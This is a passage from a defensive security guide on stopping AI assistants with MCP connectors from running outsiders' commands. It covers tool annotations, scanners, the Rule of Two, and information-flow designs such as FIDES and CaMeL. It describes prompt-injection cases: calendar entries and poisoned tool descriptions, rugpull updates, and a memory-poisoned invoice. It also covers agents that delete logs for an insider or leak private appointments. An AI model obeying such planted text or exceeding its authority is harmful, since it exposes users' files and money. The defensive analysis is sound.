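Listing tools would take less work if each connector came with a description of what its tools could do. The Model Context Protocol allows for this with annotations, which are optional labels that a connector's developer attaches to a tool. In a March 2026 post, the protocol's maintainers set out the four annotations that describe a tool's behaviour (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

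| Annotation | What it indicates | What applications should assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | It makes changes |
| Destructive | Its changes can do more than add things | It can destroy things |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | Repeating it may have an effect |
| Open-world | It deals with outside parties, as a web search does | It does |

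Applications mainly use annotations to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. They might run a read-only tool without asking and show a warning before running a destructive one. The open-world annotation also matters after the call, because it suggests that the tool's output may contain untrusted text.

The open-world label helps with step 2 of the inventory, but imperfectly. Model Context Protocol documentation for programmers gives a memory tool as an example of a tool that is not open-world. That label is reasonable as a description of what the tool contacts, but someone relying on it would miss the Monday email.

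The annotations help less with step 3 because none of the four records whether a tool runs code. A shell would count as destructive, but so would a tool that deletes old appointments. A connector that only creates new files could accurately be labeled non-destructive because it only adds things, even if one of those files is a startup script that later runs code.

Annotations are also scarce. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found them on 325 of 1,856 tools, or about 18%. The cautious defaults are meant to cover the rest, but they give an unlabelled calendar reader and an unlabelled shell the same description. The maintainers add that applications vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

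The more serious problem is that the connector's developer writes the label. A malicious developer can label a connector read-only even if it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how an application could use an annotation it couldn't trust. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint. The July specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

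Honest developers can also misjudge what their tools do. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a charting connector that passes the user's chart specification to "eval", a function that runs text as program code. Its developer probably thought of it as a charting tool, as would anyone reading its name. The researchers' automated search flagged 377 connectors in one public registry as vulnerable. They inspected 41 of these by hand and confirmed the flaw in 37.

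A tool's written description can carry an attack, because the model reads the descriptions of all its tools together. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a business-metrics tool whose description includes an instruction to blind-copy an outside address whenever the model emails a report. The assistant then leaks reports through an email tool that is itself sound. A firm that installs connectors from developers it doesn't know should count the connectors' descriptions as another source of text written by outsiders.

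Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* advises programmers never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. The firm can be slightly less strict in an inventory. If an unknown developer labels a tool destructive, the firm may as well believe it, since a dishonest developer has little reason to make a tool look worse than it is. But a label that makes a tool look safer needs support from someone other than the tool's developer.

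Even a correct annotation describes only one tool. The maintainers point out that the safety of an email search tool depends on what else the assistant can use, and they cite the calendar attack as an example. Developers at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed further annotations for trust and sensitivity, which would help applications notice dangerous combinations of tools, but the Model Context Protocol lists the proposal only as a draft.

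### Scanning for dangerous combinations

Software can do part of the inventory. In July 2025, Invariant Labs released a scanner for "toxic flows", its term for dangerous sequences of tools. The scanner maps the order in which an assistant could use its tools and records how trustworthy each tool's output is, how sensitive its data is and whether the tool could send data out. It then looks for sequences that would let an attacker do harm.

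Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two kinds of toxic flow. A data leak requires a tool that reads untrusted content, a tool that reads private data and a tool that can send information to the attacker. A destructive flow requires only a tool that reads untrusted content and one that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money. The firm's paths to the shell fit the destructive type, although the definition doesn't mention running code. The paths through the file-writing tool fit less well, because another program does the damage later. The firm should check that the scanner reports all eight of its paths and add any missing ones by hand.

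Snyk now offers the scanner as Agent Scan, which finds the assistants and connectors on a computer by reading their configuration files. A calendar that the owner linked through an online account may not appear in those files. To list a local connector's tools, Agent Scan has to start the connector, which runs whatever command is in its configuration. Scanning a malicious connector could infect the computer. Agent Scan shows the exact command and asks permission before starting each connector, and Snyk recommends using a sandbox for connectors from unfamiliar sources.

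The scanner sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis, so it depends heavily on what developers wrote about their own tools. A charting tool that secretly runs code might well pass. Other scanners read the connector's code, but they can also miss problems. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable connectors. When it only read the code, it caught both of the connectors written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it couldn't yet analyse properly. When it ran the connectors and watched what they did, it caught all nine. Nine is a small sample, but a firm that saw only the first results could have assumed that the seven JavaScript connectors were safe.

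The largest of these studies suggests that reviewing tools one at a time would find little. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers for the three abilities that data theft requires: reading outside content, reading private data and sending data out. A language model classified each tool from its description, and human reviewers checked the results. This flagged 5,666 tools. The researchers then tried the tools in a real application and confirmed that 1,062 could do what the attack needed. Of these, 1,043 had just one of the three abilities, and only two had all three. Nearly all of the confirmed tools would therefore have to be combined with others to steal data.

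Zhao and colleagues measured data theft, so their figures don't give the share of tools that can lead to code execution. They discuss running remote commands and writing arbitrary files as further attacks of the same type, and these match the two tools on the firm's list that can lead to code execution. Their reviewers took an average of 21 seconds to check the model's classification of each tool. At that speed, checking the firm's eight tools would take about three minutes, but the firm would also have to consider who can write to each source, which isn't stated in a tool's description.

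### Hazard analysis

A list of paths shows how an outsider could reach the shell, but not which harms matter most or what the firm would lose by closing a path. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes answering such questions with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method common in aviation. Analysts use STPA to look for accidents caused by interactions between working parts, as well as those caused by broken parts.

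The example is an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts with three tools, which list events, update events and send email. The developers first list everyone the agent affects, including meeting guests, and write down what each person values and how they could lose it. For example, the user values privacy, which a leak could compromise, and the guests value prompt notice, so they could miss a change of time. The developers then work out what the agent might do to cause each loss, decide which losses are serious enough to address, and write requirements to prevent them.

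In the case they describe, the user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals details of the appointment in its email to colleagues. No attacker or injected instruction is involved, so listing the paths by which outsiders could trigger code execution would never have revealed the problem.

The developers next turn each requirement into a precise rule about tool calls. For example, the calendar agent must not email event details that the recipient isn't allowed to see, and it must email every guest right after it updates an event. Rules can forbid a sequence of calls, require one, allow one without asking the user, or make the agent ask first. Separate software checks each call against the rules, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model following them.

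Doshi and colleagues tested the idea with Alloy, a language for describing a design and checking it by logic. Alloy's analyser tried every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found ways for private data to leak by email. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the participants. However, this checked only the design, and the team had yet to build the software that would enforce such rules in a real assistant. The guarantee also depends on correct labels for each tool's abilities and for the confidentiality and trustworthiness of its data. The team wants MCP to make these labels compulsory, which would prevent missing labels but not false ones. For connectors from an open market, they suggest using only trusted vendors or having someone certify the labels.

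They also deliberately chose a narrow agent, arguing that a general-purpose assistant is too broad for anyone to state precise requirements. An assistant with eight tools and an instruction to "take care of it" has this problem, but the firm could still analyse one job at a time. The people affected by the monthly report include the clients, whose files are on the computer, and the colleague, who needs the report on time. Running a stranger's command in the shell could expose the clients' files, while banning the shell could leave the colleague without the report. The firm could then consider both losses when choosing a rule.

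### How a bad inventory shows itself

A reviewer who rates tools one at a time can list every tool and still miss every path between them. The calendar gets a "low", as it did from LayerX, because it only reads appointments. The shell gets a "high", with a note that only the owner uses it. Each rating is defensible, but nothing in the document connects the two tools. If no line in the inventory names a pair of tools, the reviewer stopped before step 4.

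The other common failure is missing a connector added after the review. In the earlier example, the firm's owner gave her shell standing permission in March and connected her calendar in April, so even a careful review in March would have missed the calendar-to-shell path. Comparing the inventory's date with the connectors' installation dates would expose the gap. Some additions also create more paths than others. Four sources and two tools that can lead to code execution make eight paths. Connecting a team chat that outsiders can join would add two more, while adding a package installer instead would add four.

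The list can go out of date even if nobody installs anything. The MCP specification lets a server change its set of tools over time. CrowdStrike describes a "rugpull", in which a connector is harmless when a team adopts it but turns malicious in an update weeks later. CrowdStrike recommends pinning each connector to a known version and approving upgrades by hand. This works for software on the firm's own computers, but a connector that runs on its provider's servers can change without the firm updating anything.

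Invariant Labs' scanner warns when a tool's description has changed, which catches some of these cases, but a developer can change what a tool does without changing its description. The scanner also shows tools on its approved list in green, even if a later scan detects an issue. The firm should therefore clear that list whenever it repeats the review, and repeat the review whenever it adds a connector or an existing one gains a tool.

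## Choosing a rule: ban, separate, ask or allow

Once the firm has listed the paths from outside messages to running code, it needs a rule for what the assistant may do along them. It has five to choose from:

- a ban on every path from mail or calendar to code
- the NCSC's privilege rule, which cuts a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads
- Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which limits how many risky abilities an assistant can have at once
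- LayerX's minimum of explicit, informed consent, given at least once
- user choice, which leaves the decision to the person who installs the tools

A filter that reliably caught malicious text would make most of this unnecessary, but nobody has one. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar tricks. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they beat most of the defences over 90% of the time. The five rules therefore restrict what the assistant can do or specify who must approve it.

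### A ban on every path to code

LayerX concluded in its report on Claude Desktop that a calendar event "should never be able to compromise an endpoint", meaning a user's computer. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. This covers emailing client files to a stranger as well as running code. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they recommend building agents that are deliberately limited in what they can do.

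The version of the ban worth considering forbids only influence levels 3 and 4, where a message shapes or supplies the command. If the owner asked the assistant to check their events, it could read them, answer questions and draft replies, but it couldn't use the shell or write files that another program might run. If a colleague emailed a request to rerun the monthly report, the assistant could only pass it on to the owner.

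One objection is that the colleague's request is legitimate and the firm has an assistant to handle such errands. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that a mail and calendar assistant should very rarely need untrusted text to determine which actions it takes. They suggest having the assistant settle its plan before it reads anything. If the user asked it to send today's schedule to their boss, it would commit to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address, and nothing in the calendar could add another step.

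That works when the user's instruction names the actions, but neither of the firm's requests does. With "Take care of it", the actions depend on what the calendar contains, and in the colleague's case the request itself comes from the email. Willison quotes a similar warning from Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. Stuckey considered it safer to have an agent add ingredients to a shopping cart than to tell it to "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed".

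The owner can avoid the problem by typing "run the monthly report script" herself, which takes a few seconds a month. A software project that wants an agent to test every bug report from the public has no workaround this easy.

Fixing the list of tools isn't enough if the list includes a shell. In the schedule example, a planted instruction could still change the body of the email to the boss. With a shell, it could change the command itself, so a plan that only said "run a shell command" would let the attacker choose the command. Restricting the shell to a few commands gives only limited protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that may only search for files and move them. A planted instruction could still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive. The plan would have to contain the exact command, with no part filled in from the calendar.

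A ban also tempts people to work around it. If the assistant won't act on an email, the owner may paste the email into the chat box, and the assistant then receives the stranger's words as if she had written them.

### Privileges that drop to the author's

David C of the NCSC takes his rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The firm wouldn't give a random outsider access to its shell, so a model reading that outsider's email shouldn't have access either. The rule would have stopped Tymshare's compiler from writing to the billing file, because the user who named the file had no right to write to it.

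Unlike the ban, the privilege rule distinguishes between the colleague and a stranger. If the firm already lets her run the report script, the assistant may run it for her. It may not run other commands for her, because she isn't allowed to run them herself.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario that shows why this limit matters. An organisation gives an agent broad access to install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group. The agent would have refused under the privilege rule.

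The owner's calendar is harder because the assistant reads her own entries together with those of colleagues and strangers. David C doesn't discuss mixed authorship. On a cautious reading, the assistant keeps only the privileges that all the authors share. A single invitation from a stranger would then stop it from opening the folder with the Q3 figures, even though the owner herself wrote the entry asking for it.

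Applied strictly, the rule would make the assistant almost useless. A stranger has no right to read the owner's mail, so after opening one stranger's email the assistant couldn't open the next. David C's example is milder and removes only "privileged tools". Opening another email does no damage unless the assistant can then do something with what it has read. The firm could treat the shell, the file-writing tool and mail to new addresses as privileged and leave the reading tools alone. It could also have the calendar tool return only the owner's own entries when she wants the assistant to act on them.

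The rule also requires the firm to know who wrote each piece of text, which it can't tell from the sender's name alone. The colleague may have forwarded a supplier's message, or someone may be impersonating her. A later section covers how to check senders.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) looks at what an assistant can do within one session. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent have no more than two of three properties:

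- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state, for example by editing or deleting files, or communicate externally

Meta drew on an earlier rule from Google's Chrome team for writing code that handles untrustworthy input, and on Willison's earlier "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which lets an attacker steal data. The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta added changes of state, which extends the idea to attacks like the one on Claude Desktop, where the attacker wants to run something and may not need to send anything out.

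Meta's main example is an imaginary Email-Bot that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to gather private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack succeeds because the bot has all three properties, and removing any one would prevent it. Without A, the bot reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, and never processes the spam. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no real data, so the attacker gains nothing. Without C, it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

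Another of Meta's examples is closer to the firm's shell. An internal coding agent writes and runs code across a company's systems, so it needs both B and C. The developers want it to work with little supervision or interruption, so they remove A. They filter what the agent reads by authorship to keep out text written by strangers, and people review anything the filter may have blocked by mistake.

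The firm's assistant has all three properties as soon as the owner asks about her events. Meta allows this only with a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". For the colleague's request, the firm could remove A by connecting the assistant only to mail from within the firm. The assistant could then run the report without asking. Removing B wouldn't work because the script needs the firm's own figures.

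#### One-way switches

Meta allows an agent to change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with A and C, searching the internet without access to internal systems. It then switches to A and B, losing the ability to communicate externally and gaining access to those systems. What it read online is still in its context and could still mislead it, but it can no longer send anything out. The switch must be one-way, because an agent that regained external communication could send out the private data it had read.

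The firm's assistant could look up exchange rates on the web, then lose access to its web and mail tools before opening the client files. Meta's example mentions only communication, but the assistant would also have to lose access to the shell and the file-writing tool, because a planted command could delete the client files without an outside connection.

By the same reasoning, the assistant could run the monthly report first, while it has read only the owner's words and the firm's own files. It could then give up access to the shell, file writing and outgoing mail before opening the inbox. By the time it read a stranger's email, the command would already have run. This order doesn't help if the request to run the report is in the inbox.

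Meta also lets an agent have all three properties across separate sessions, because a new session starts with an empty context. That protection fails if the assistant carries notes from one session to the next.

#### Willison's objection

Meta's diagram of the rule originally marked every combination of two properties as "safe". Willison objected in November 2025 that A and C together are not safe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

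Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only where it can't affect anything important, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes B harder to judge. Someone who took B to mean private data would probably have approved Cline's triage job, even though the shared cache connected it to Cline's publishing credentials. The firm could make the same mistake if it disconnected the tool that reads files and concluded that it had removed B, because the shell runs on the owner's computer and can still open those files.

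Willison still considers the Rule of Two the best practical advice. Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user approves a warning without reading it. Meta also admits that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background with nobody to approve their actions.

### Consent and user choice

LayerX's minimum is easier to meet, because the user only has to give informed consent once. Its advice to users is much stricter, recommending that they not use MCP connectors on systems where security matters until vendors add meaningful safeguards.

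One-time consent is a problem because it also covers messages nobody has written yet. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar weakness in systems that check permissions only at startup, where an attacker can later exploit a stale "allow" decision. The owner's standing permission for the shell was similarly stale by the time the stranger's invitation arrived.

A defender of the consent rule could answer that the owner never gave informed permission, because nobody asked her about the path from calendar to shell. The firm has at most eight such paths, so the assistant could ask her about each one, and she would probably say no to nearly all of them. On this reading, the rule is a ban that the owner can lift one path at a time. But once she lifts it for a path, her permission covers every later message on that path, whoever sends it.

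User choice, Anthropic's position in its reply to LayerX, removes even those questions. The best argument for it is that users differ. A developer who tests connectors on a spare laptop with no saved passwords can sensibly allow things that the firm can't, and a ban built into the product would stop both. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body founded by leading AI companies, likewise describes some users as more skilled and more tolerant of risk than others, and treats security as a responsibility shared by users, developers and the companies that deploy agents.

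Willison calls asking users to make security decisions of this kind "an unfair burden to place on almost any user." He was writing about an AI browser that acts inside the user's logged-in accounts, but connectors raise the same problem. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the Model Context Protocol's own specification acknowledges that the protocol can open paths to code execution and can't enforce consent itself, so applications and connectors have to enforce it. An application that leaves the decision to the user gives it to the person least likely to understand it.

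The Frontier Model Forum would respond by teaching users about the risks and making permissions easier to grant and revoke. Willison is sceptical because he thinks the average user never really learned to avoid computer viruses either.

### The five rules applied to the firm's two requests

For the first request, the table assumes that a stranger's entry on the calendar contains a command.

| Rule | "Check my latest events and take care of it" | The colleague's email asking for the monthly report |
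|---|---|---|
| Ban | Reads the events and does tasks that need no code; the command can't run | Tells the owner, who runs the script herself |
| Privilege rule | Loses the shell and other privileged tools on reading the stranger's entry; the command can't run | Runs the script if the colleague is entitled to run it and really wrote the email |
| Agents Rule of Two | May run a command only with approval or another reliable check | Runs the script with approval, or without it if the assistant reads only trusted senders' mail |
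| Informed consent at least once | Runs the command if the owner has ever agreed to the path from calendar to shell | Runs the script if she has ever agreed to the path from mail to shell |
| User choice | Runs the command if her settings allow the shell to run without asking | Runs the script on the same condition |

The ban and the privilege rule both stop the stranger's command. Only the consent rule and user choice let it run with nobody watching. Under the Rule of Two, the outcome may depend on whether the owner reads what she approves. How often people do so is covered in a later section.

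The stricter rules differ mainly in how they handle the colleague's request. The ban treats her like a stranger, which is simple but takes the firm a little extra time. The privilege rule and the Rule of Two can let her request through, but the firm then has to be right about who she is and what else her email contains.

The table covers only code, and a ban on code alone would still allow someone to steal the client files by email. The Rule of Two covers both dangers, as does the broader principle that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose. The firm can also combine rules, for example by banning strangers' text from influencing code and applying the privilege rule to colleagues.

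### The precedent of executable email

Makers of email software faced a similar decision about 25 years ago. In March 1999 the Melissa virus spread in a Word document that contained a macro, a small program stored inside the file. When someone opened the document and the macro ran, it mailed copies to the first 50 entries in the victim's Outlook address book. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm arrived as a script disguised as a text file. Opening it sent copies to all of the victim's contacts.

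The following month, Microsoft released a security update that stopped Outlook from opening or saving dozens of types of attachment that could run code, including programs and scripts. The update also blocked scripts inside messages and made Outlook ask the user before letting another program read the address book or send mail.

This was nearly a ban, with some exceptions. Administrators of Microsoft's mail server could change the list of blocked types, and later versions let individual users unblock a type by editing the system's settings. Word and Excel files stayed off the list even though Melissa had used one, presumably because offices couldn't work without exchanging them. Compressed archives also got through, and later worms spread inside them.

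Macros from the internet stayed available for much longer. For years Office disabled them but showed a button to enable them, and attackers put instructions to click it in their documents. In 2022 Microsoft began to block these macros by default on Windows and removed the button. Windows marks files that come from the internet, and Office blocks macros in marked files. Microsoft paused the change that July after customer feedback, then resumed it within weeks. Users can still remove the mark, and organisations can exempt trusted folders and publishers. Attackers moved to other formats, such as disk images, whose contents sometimes didn't carry the mark.

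The enabling button is a close but discouraging precedent for LayerX's consent rule. Office asked about each document, which is more than LayerX's minimum requires, and people still clicked often enough for attackers to rely on it. The precedent better supports a ban with exceptions. Few people need to run a stranger's program straight from a message, and those who do can take an extra step, so Microsoft could block most cases without making email useless.

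One important difference is that Outlook could recognise a script by its file type, while the entry in LayerX's demonstration was two lines of plain English, with no file type to block. The firm can't filter out such instructions the way Outlook blocked scripts, so its ban has to apply to what the assistant can do after reading them. Office's mark on downloaded files is a more useful model because it records where a file came from, whatever it contains. But the mark covers a whole file, while an assistant mixes text from many sources before it writes a command. The next section explains how software can track sources through that mixture.

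David C fears that AI applications will repeat the history of SQL injection, which became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

### Official and industry guidance in 2026

The joint guidance published in May by Australia and its partners is closer to the ban than to user choice. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the firm's problem, attackers send phishing emails that get an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They don't specifically forbid messages from triggering code, but an assistant that takes commands from email on a computer full of client files could hardly count as low-risk.

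They also recommend dividing work between agents with separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", and strictly controlling what passes between them. In the firm, one agent could read mail without shell access, while another could run the report without seeing any mail. The division would achieve little if the first agent sent the second a free-text summary, because the summary could contain a stranger's command. It would work much better if the first agent could only pick a script from a fixed list.

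The agencies say a person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This fits the Rule of Two and rules out an assistant that asks for approval only when it is uncertain.

The agencies also advise that agents based on language models consider how trustworthy a data source is when making decisions. This recommendation is weaker because it leaves the judgement to the same model that the text may be manipulating. The firm would do better to rely on the hard constraints the agencies recommend, which an agent can't override.

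The guidance also suggests looking for lower-risk ways to handle repetitive tasks. The firm could have its computer's ordinary scheduler run the monthly report on a fixed date. The colleague would then need to ask only when something went wrong and the report had to be rerun.

In June the Frontier Model Forum advised developers not to rely only on detecting prompt injection. It recommended enforcing limits on tools and actions outside the model's reasoning, where no text in the context can override them. It was more cautious about banning combinations of abilities, which it described as one proposed mitigation that may suit higher-risk uses but may make agents less useful. The version it described, Willison's trifecta, would allow an assistant that can't communicate externally, even if a calendar entry could make its shell delete every client file. Meta's version would cover this case, so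 it suits the firm's decision better.

Two government agencies have also published guidance. The US National Security Agency's information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that agents, especially those that use the protocol, bring risks that established defences don't adequately address. In August, the NCSC issued interim advice after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. It recommended sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace this advice, so a firm that adopts a rule now should review it when the new guidance appears.

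## Enforcing the rule by tracking where data came from

To keep outsiders' text from controlling the shell, software has to check whether such text could have influenced each command the assistant asks to run. The command's wording won't reveal this, since LayerX's calendar entry read like an ordinary reminder. Integrity control records where a text came from and ignores its content, so it treats an attack the same way however clever it is.

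### Biba's model and the low-water-mark rule

Kenneth Biba described integrity control in a 1977 report for the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation. The best-known security model of the time was designed to stop secret information from reaching people who weren't cleared to see it. Biba addressed the opposite danger, that unreliable data would corrupt reliable data. His model gives every program and piece of data an integrity level. A program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it.

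Applied strictly, the model would stop an assistant that the firm trusts with a shell from opening a stranger's email. A more practical variant, the low-water-mark rule, lets a program read anything but then lowers the program's level to match what it read.

For an AI assistant, the rule uses integrity labels, which are marks on data or on a session that record how far their source is trusted. Suppose the firm has two labels: 2 for the owner's words and the firm's own files, and 1 for anything an outsider could have written. If L is the session's label, the rule has two parts:

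- After each read, L becomes min(L, D), where D is the label of the data.
- A tool call goes ahead only if L ≥ T, where T is the label that the tool requires.

Ordinary software outside the model calculates the label, so nothing written in an email can raise it. The effect is close to the NCSC's privilege rule, with privileges removed automatically.

The firm would set T to 2 for the shell and for sending mail, and to 1 for tools that only read. Writing files needs more care, because if a session at level 1 could edit the monthly report script, a line written by a stranger would run the next time the owner ran the script. Biba's ban on writing upwards prevents this. The software can refuse the edit, or it can give the edited file label 1 and have the shell refuse to run it. Either way, labels have to stay with files, so that an attachment saved on Monday still counts as outside text on Thursday.

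### The calendar request, call by call

Suppose a calendar holds two entries. The owner wrote "Send Q3 figures to the accountant", and a stranger sent an invitation containing a command to download and run a project. The owner then tells the assistant, "check my latest events and take care of it".

| Event | Label required (T) | Session label before | Result | Session label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
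| The owner's request arrives | None | 2 | The session starts | 2 |
| Read calendar | 1 | 2 | Allowed; returns both entries | 1 |
| Read files (the Q3 folder) | 1 | 1 | Allowed | 1 |
| Run the stranger's shell command | 2 | 1 | Refused | 1 |

The session's label falls to 1 when the calendar tool returns the stranger's entry. Reading the firm's own files, which are labeled 2, doesn't raise it again, because the session keeps the lower of the two labels. The software then refuses the shell command, which requires a label of 2. It does this even if the model is following the stranger's instructions, because the check doesn't rely on the model to detect the attack.

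The software also has to check the label the session will have after a call, because one call can both read and act. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside address in a single step. If the software checked only the session's label before the call, it would let the call through, because the session hasn't yet read the ledger. A shell command that downloads a script and runs it poses the same problem. But if the firm declared that its shell can bring in outside text, the rule would refuse every shell command. The firm would do better to give the report script its own tool, which runs only that script and fetches nothing.

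### Why a label that only falls blocks useful work

The next sensible step in the session would be to email the Q3 figures to the accountant. The owner wrote that entry and wants it done, but sending mail requires label 2, so the software refuses. If she then types "run the monthly report" in the same session, the software refuses that too, although both the request and the script are hers.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if an assistant is refused an action because its label is too low, nothing it reads afterwards can reverse the refusal, since reading can lower the label but never raise it. An assistant that starts the day by reading the inbox would lose shell access at the first email from a stranger and not get it back for the rest of the session. Secrecy systems had the reverse problem. Under a scheme Clark Weissman introduced in 1969, someone who consulted an unclassified dictionary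 while writing a secret report turned the dictionary into a secret document.

The owner can start a new session at label 2, but the assistant then forgets what it was doing. Labelling each calendar entry separately also helps, because the tool could return only her own entries when she wants something done, but it doesn't help when the assistant needs to read other people's too. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the label on a model's context can quickly become too restrictive, and points to designs that keep outside text out of that context.

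### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Willison proposed such a design in 2023 and called it the dual LLM pattern. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but can't call tools. Ordinary software between them stores outside text in named variables.

If the owner asks for a summary of a supplier's latest email, the planning model generates instructions for the software to fetch the email and store it as X, have the quarantined model summarise X and store the result as Y, and show Y to the owner. The planning model uses the names X and Y but never receives their contents. An instruction in the email could corrupt the summary, but the quarantined model has no tools that it could be made to misuse.

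#### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines this pattern with labels in FIDES, a Microsoft research system. FIDES hides a tool's result from the planning model only if the result would lower the label of the model's context. The model can therefore read the owner's entries directly but sees a stranger's entry only as a variable.

The planning model sometimes needs information about a hidden value. It can query the quarantined model, which has to answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The software enforces the format as the quarantined model generates its answer, so the answer can't carry a stranger's sentence to the planning model.

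Before each tool call, FIDES checks the label of the planning model's context and the labels of the call's arguments. It checks both because the model could pass a variable containing the stranger's command to the shell without reading the command. The context would still have label 2, but the argument would have label 1, so FIDES would refuse the call. With this design, the owner could ask about her events and then run the monthly report in the same session, because the planning model would never have seen the stranger's entry.

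FIDES also labels data by who may read it. When it combines two sources, only people allowed to read both may receive the result. For example, if the owner and the accountant may read one client file, and the owner and a colleague may read another, a summary of both can go only to the owner. This would help prevent the theft of client files by email.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, settles the whole plan before anything reads outside text. As Girrens and Wang (2026) describe it in *SPA*, the planning model turns the user's request into a program, and an interpreter runs the program while the quarantined model handles any outside text. The planning model never sees the resulting values, so they can't lead it to rewrite the program.

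CaMeL tags each value with "capabilities" that record where the data came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these capabilities against a policy written for that tool. The firm could, for instance, require that the address on an outgoing email come from the owner's request or her own contacts. Such a policy can express more than a single ranking of trust. But someone has to write a policy for every tool, and Girrens and Wang point out that the protection depends on each one being correct and complete.

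### Assistants that remember

CaMeL and FIDES protect a single request, but a personal assistant usually keeps notes between requests. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an assistant on Monday to retrieve an invoice and remember its details, but an attacker has put their own account number on the invoice. On Tuesday the user says to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The assistant can then pay the attacker even though it follows the user's plan exactly and obeys no injected instruction.

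Their system, SPA, writes a complete plan for each request in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query the quarantined model, show something to the user, choose between branches, and repeat. The language allows no other computation, so a checker can work out every label in the plan before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, SPA ends the request without letting the planning model try again. Girrens and Wang chose this because repeated attempts could let hostile content influence later plans.

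SPA stores each result with its label and a short description. Later, the planning model receives the description but not the result. If the plan retrieves the result, it keeps its original label. Even days later, a stranger's line that the assistant had saved as the owner's preference would therefore still have label 1.

The checker also tracks decisions, so a step that runs only if an email has certain content takes on the email's label. Suppose the firm's plan was "if the email asks for the March report, run the March script". The owner's side has fixed the exact command, and the email affects only whether it runs. SPA would still block the command, because the shell step inherits label 1. For the colleague and the stranger alike, strict tracking blocks influence level 3, where a message affects which tool the assistant calls, as well as level 4, where the message supplies the code.

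### Recovering after a refusal

APPA, the system that Kravchenko and colleagues describe, starts from the low-water-mark rule but adds approved ways to continue after a refusal. The assistant may be able to complete a missing earlier step, get approval for the call, or pass the data through a cleaning program that the firm has registered. Approval covers one exact call and doesn't change the session's label, so permission to run the March report doesn't extend to the next command.

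APPA also offers a way to avoid lowering the main session's label. The assistant can open a temporary branch, which starts with a copy of the conversation and its current label. The branch reads the outside text, which lowers only the branch's label. It then fills in a form that the main session defined beforehand, and the software discards everything else. The form can contain numbers within set limits or items from a fixed list, but no free text.

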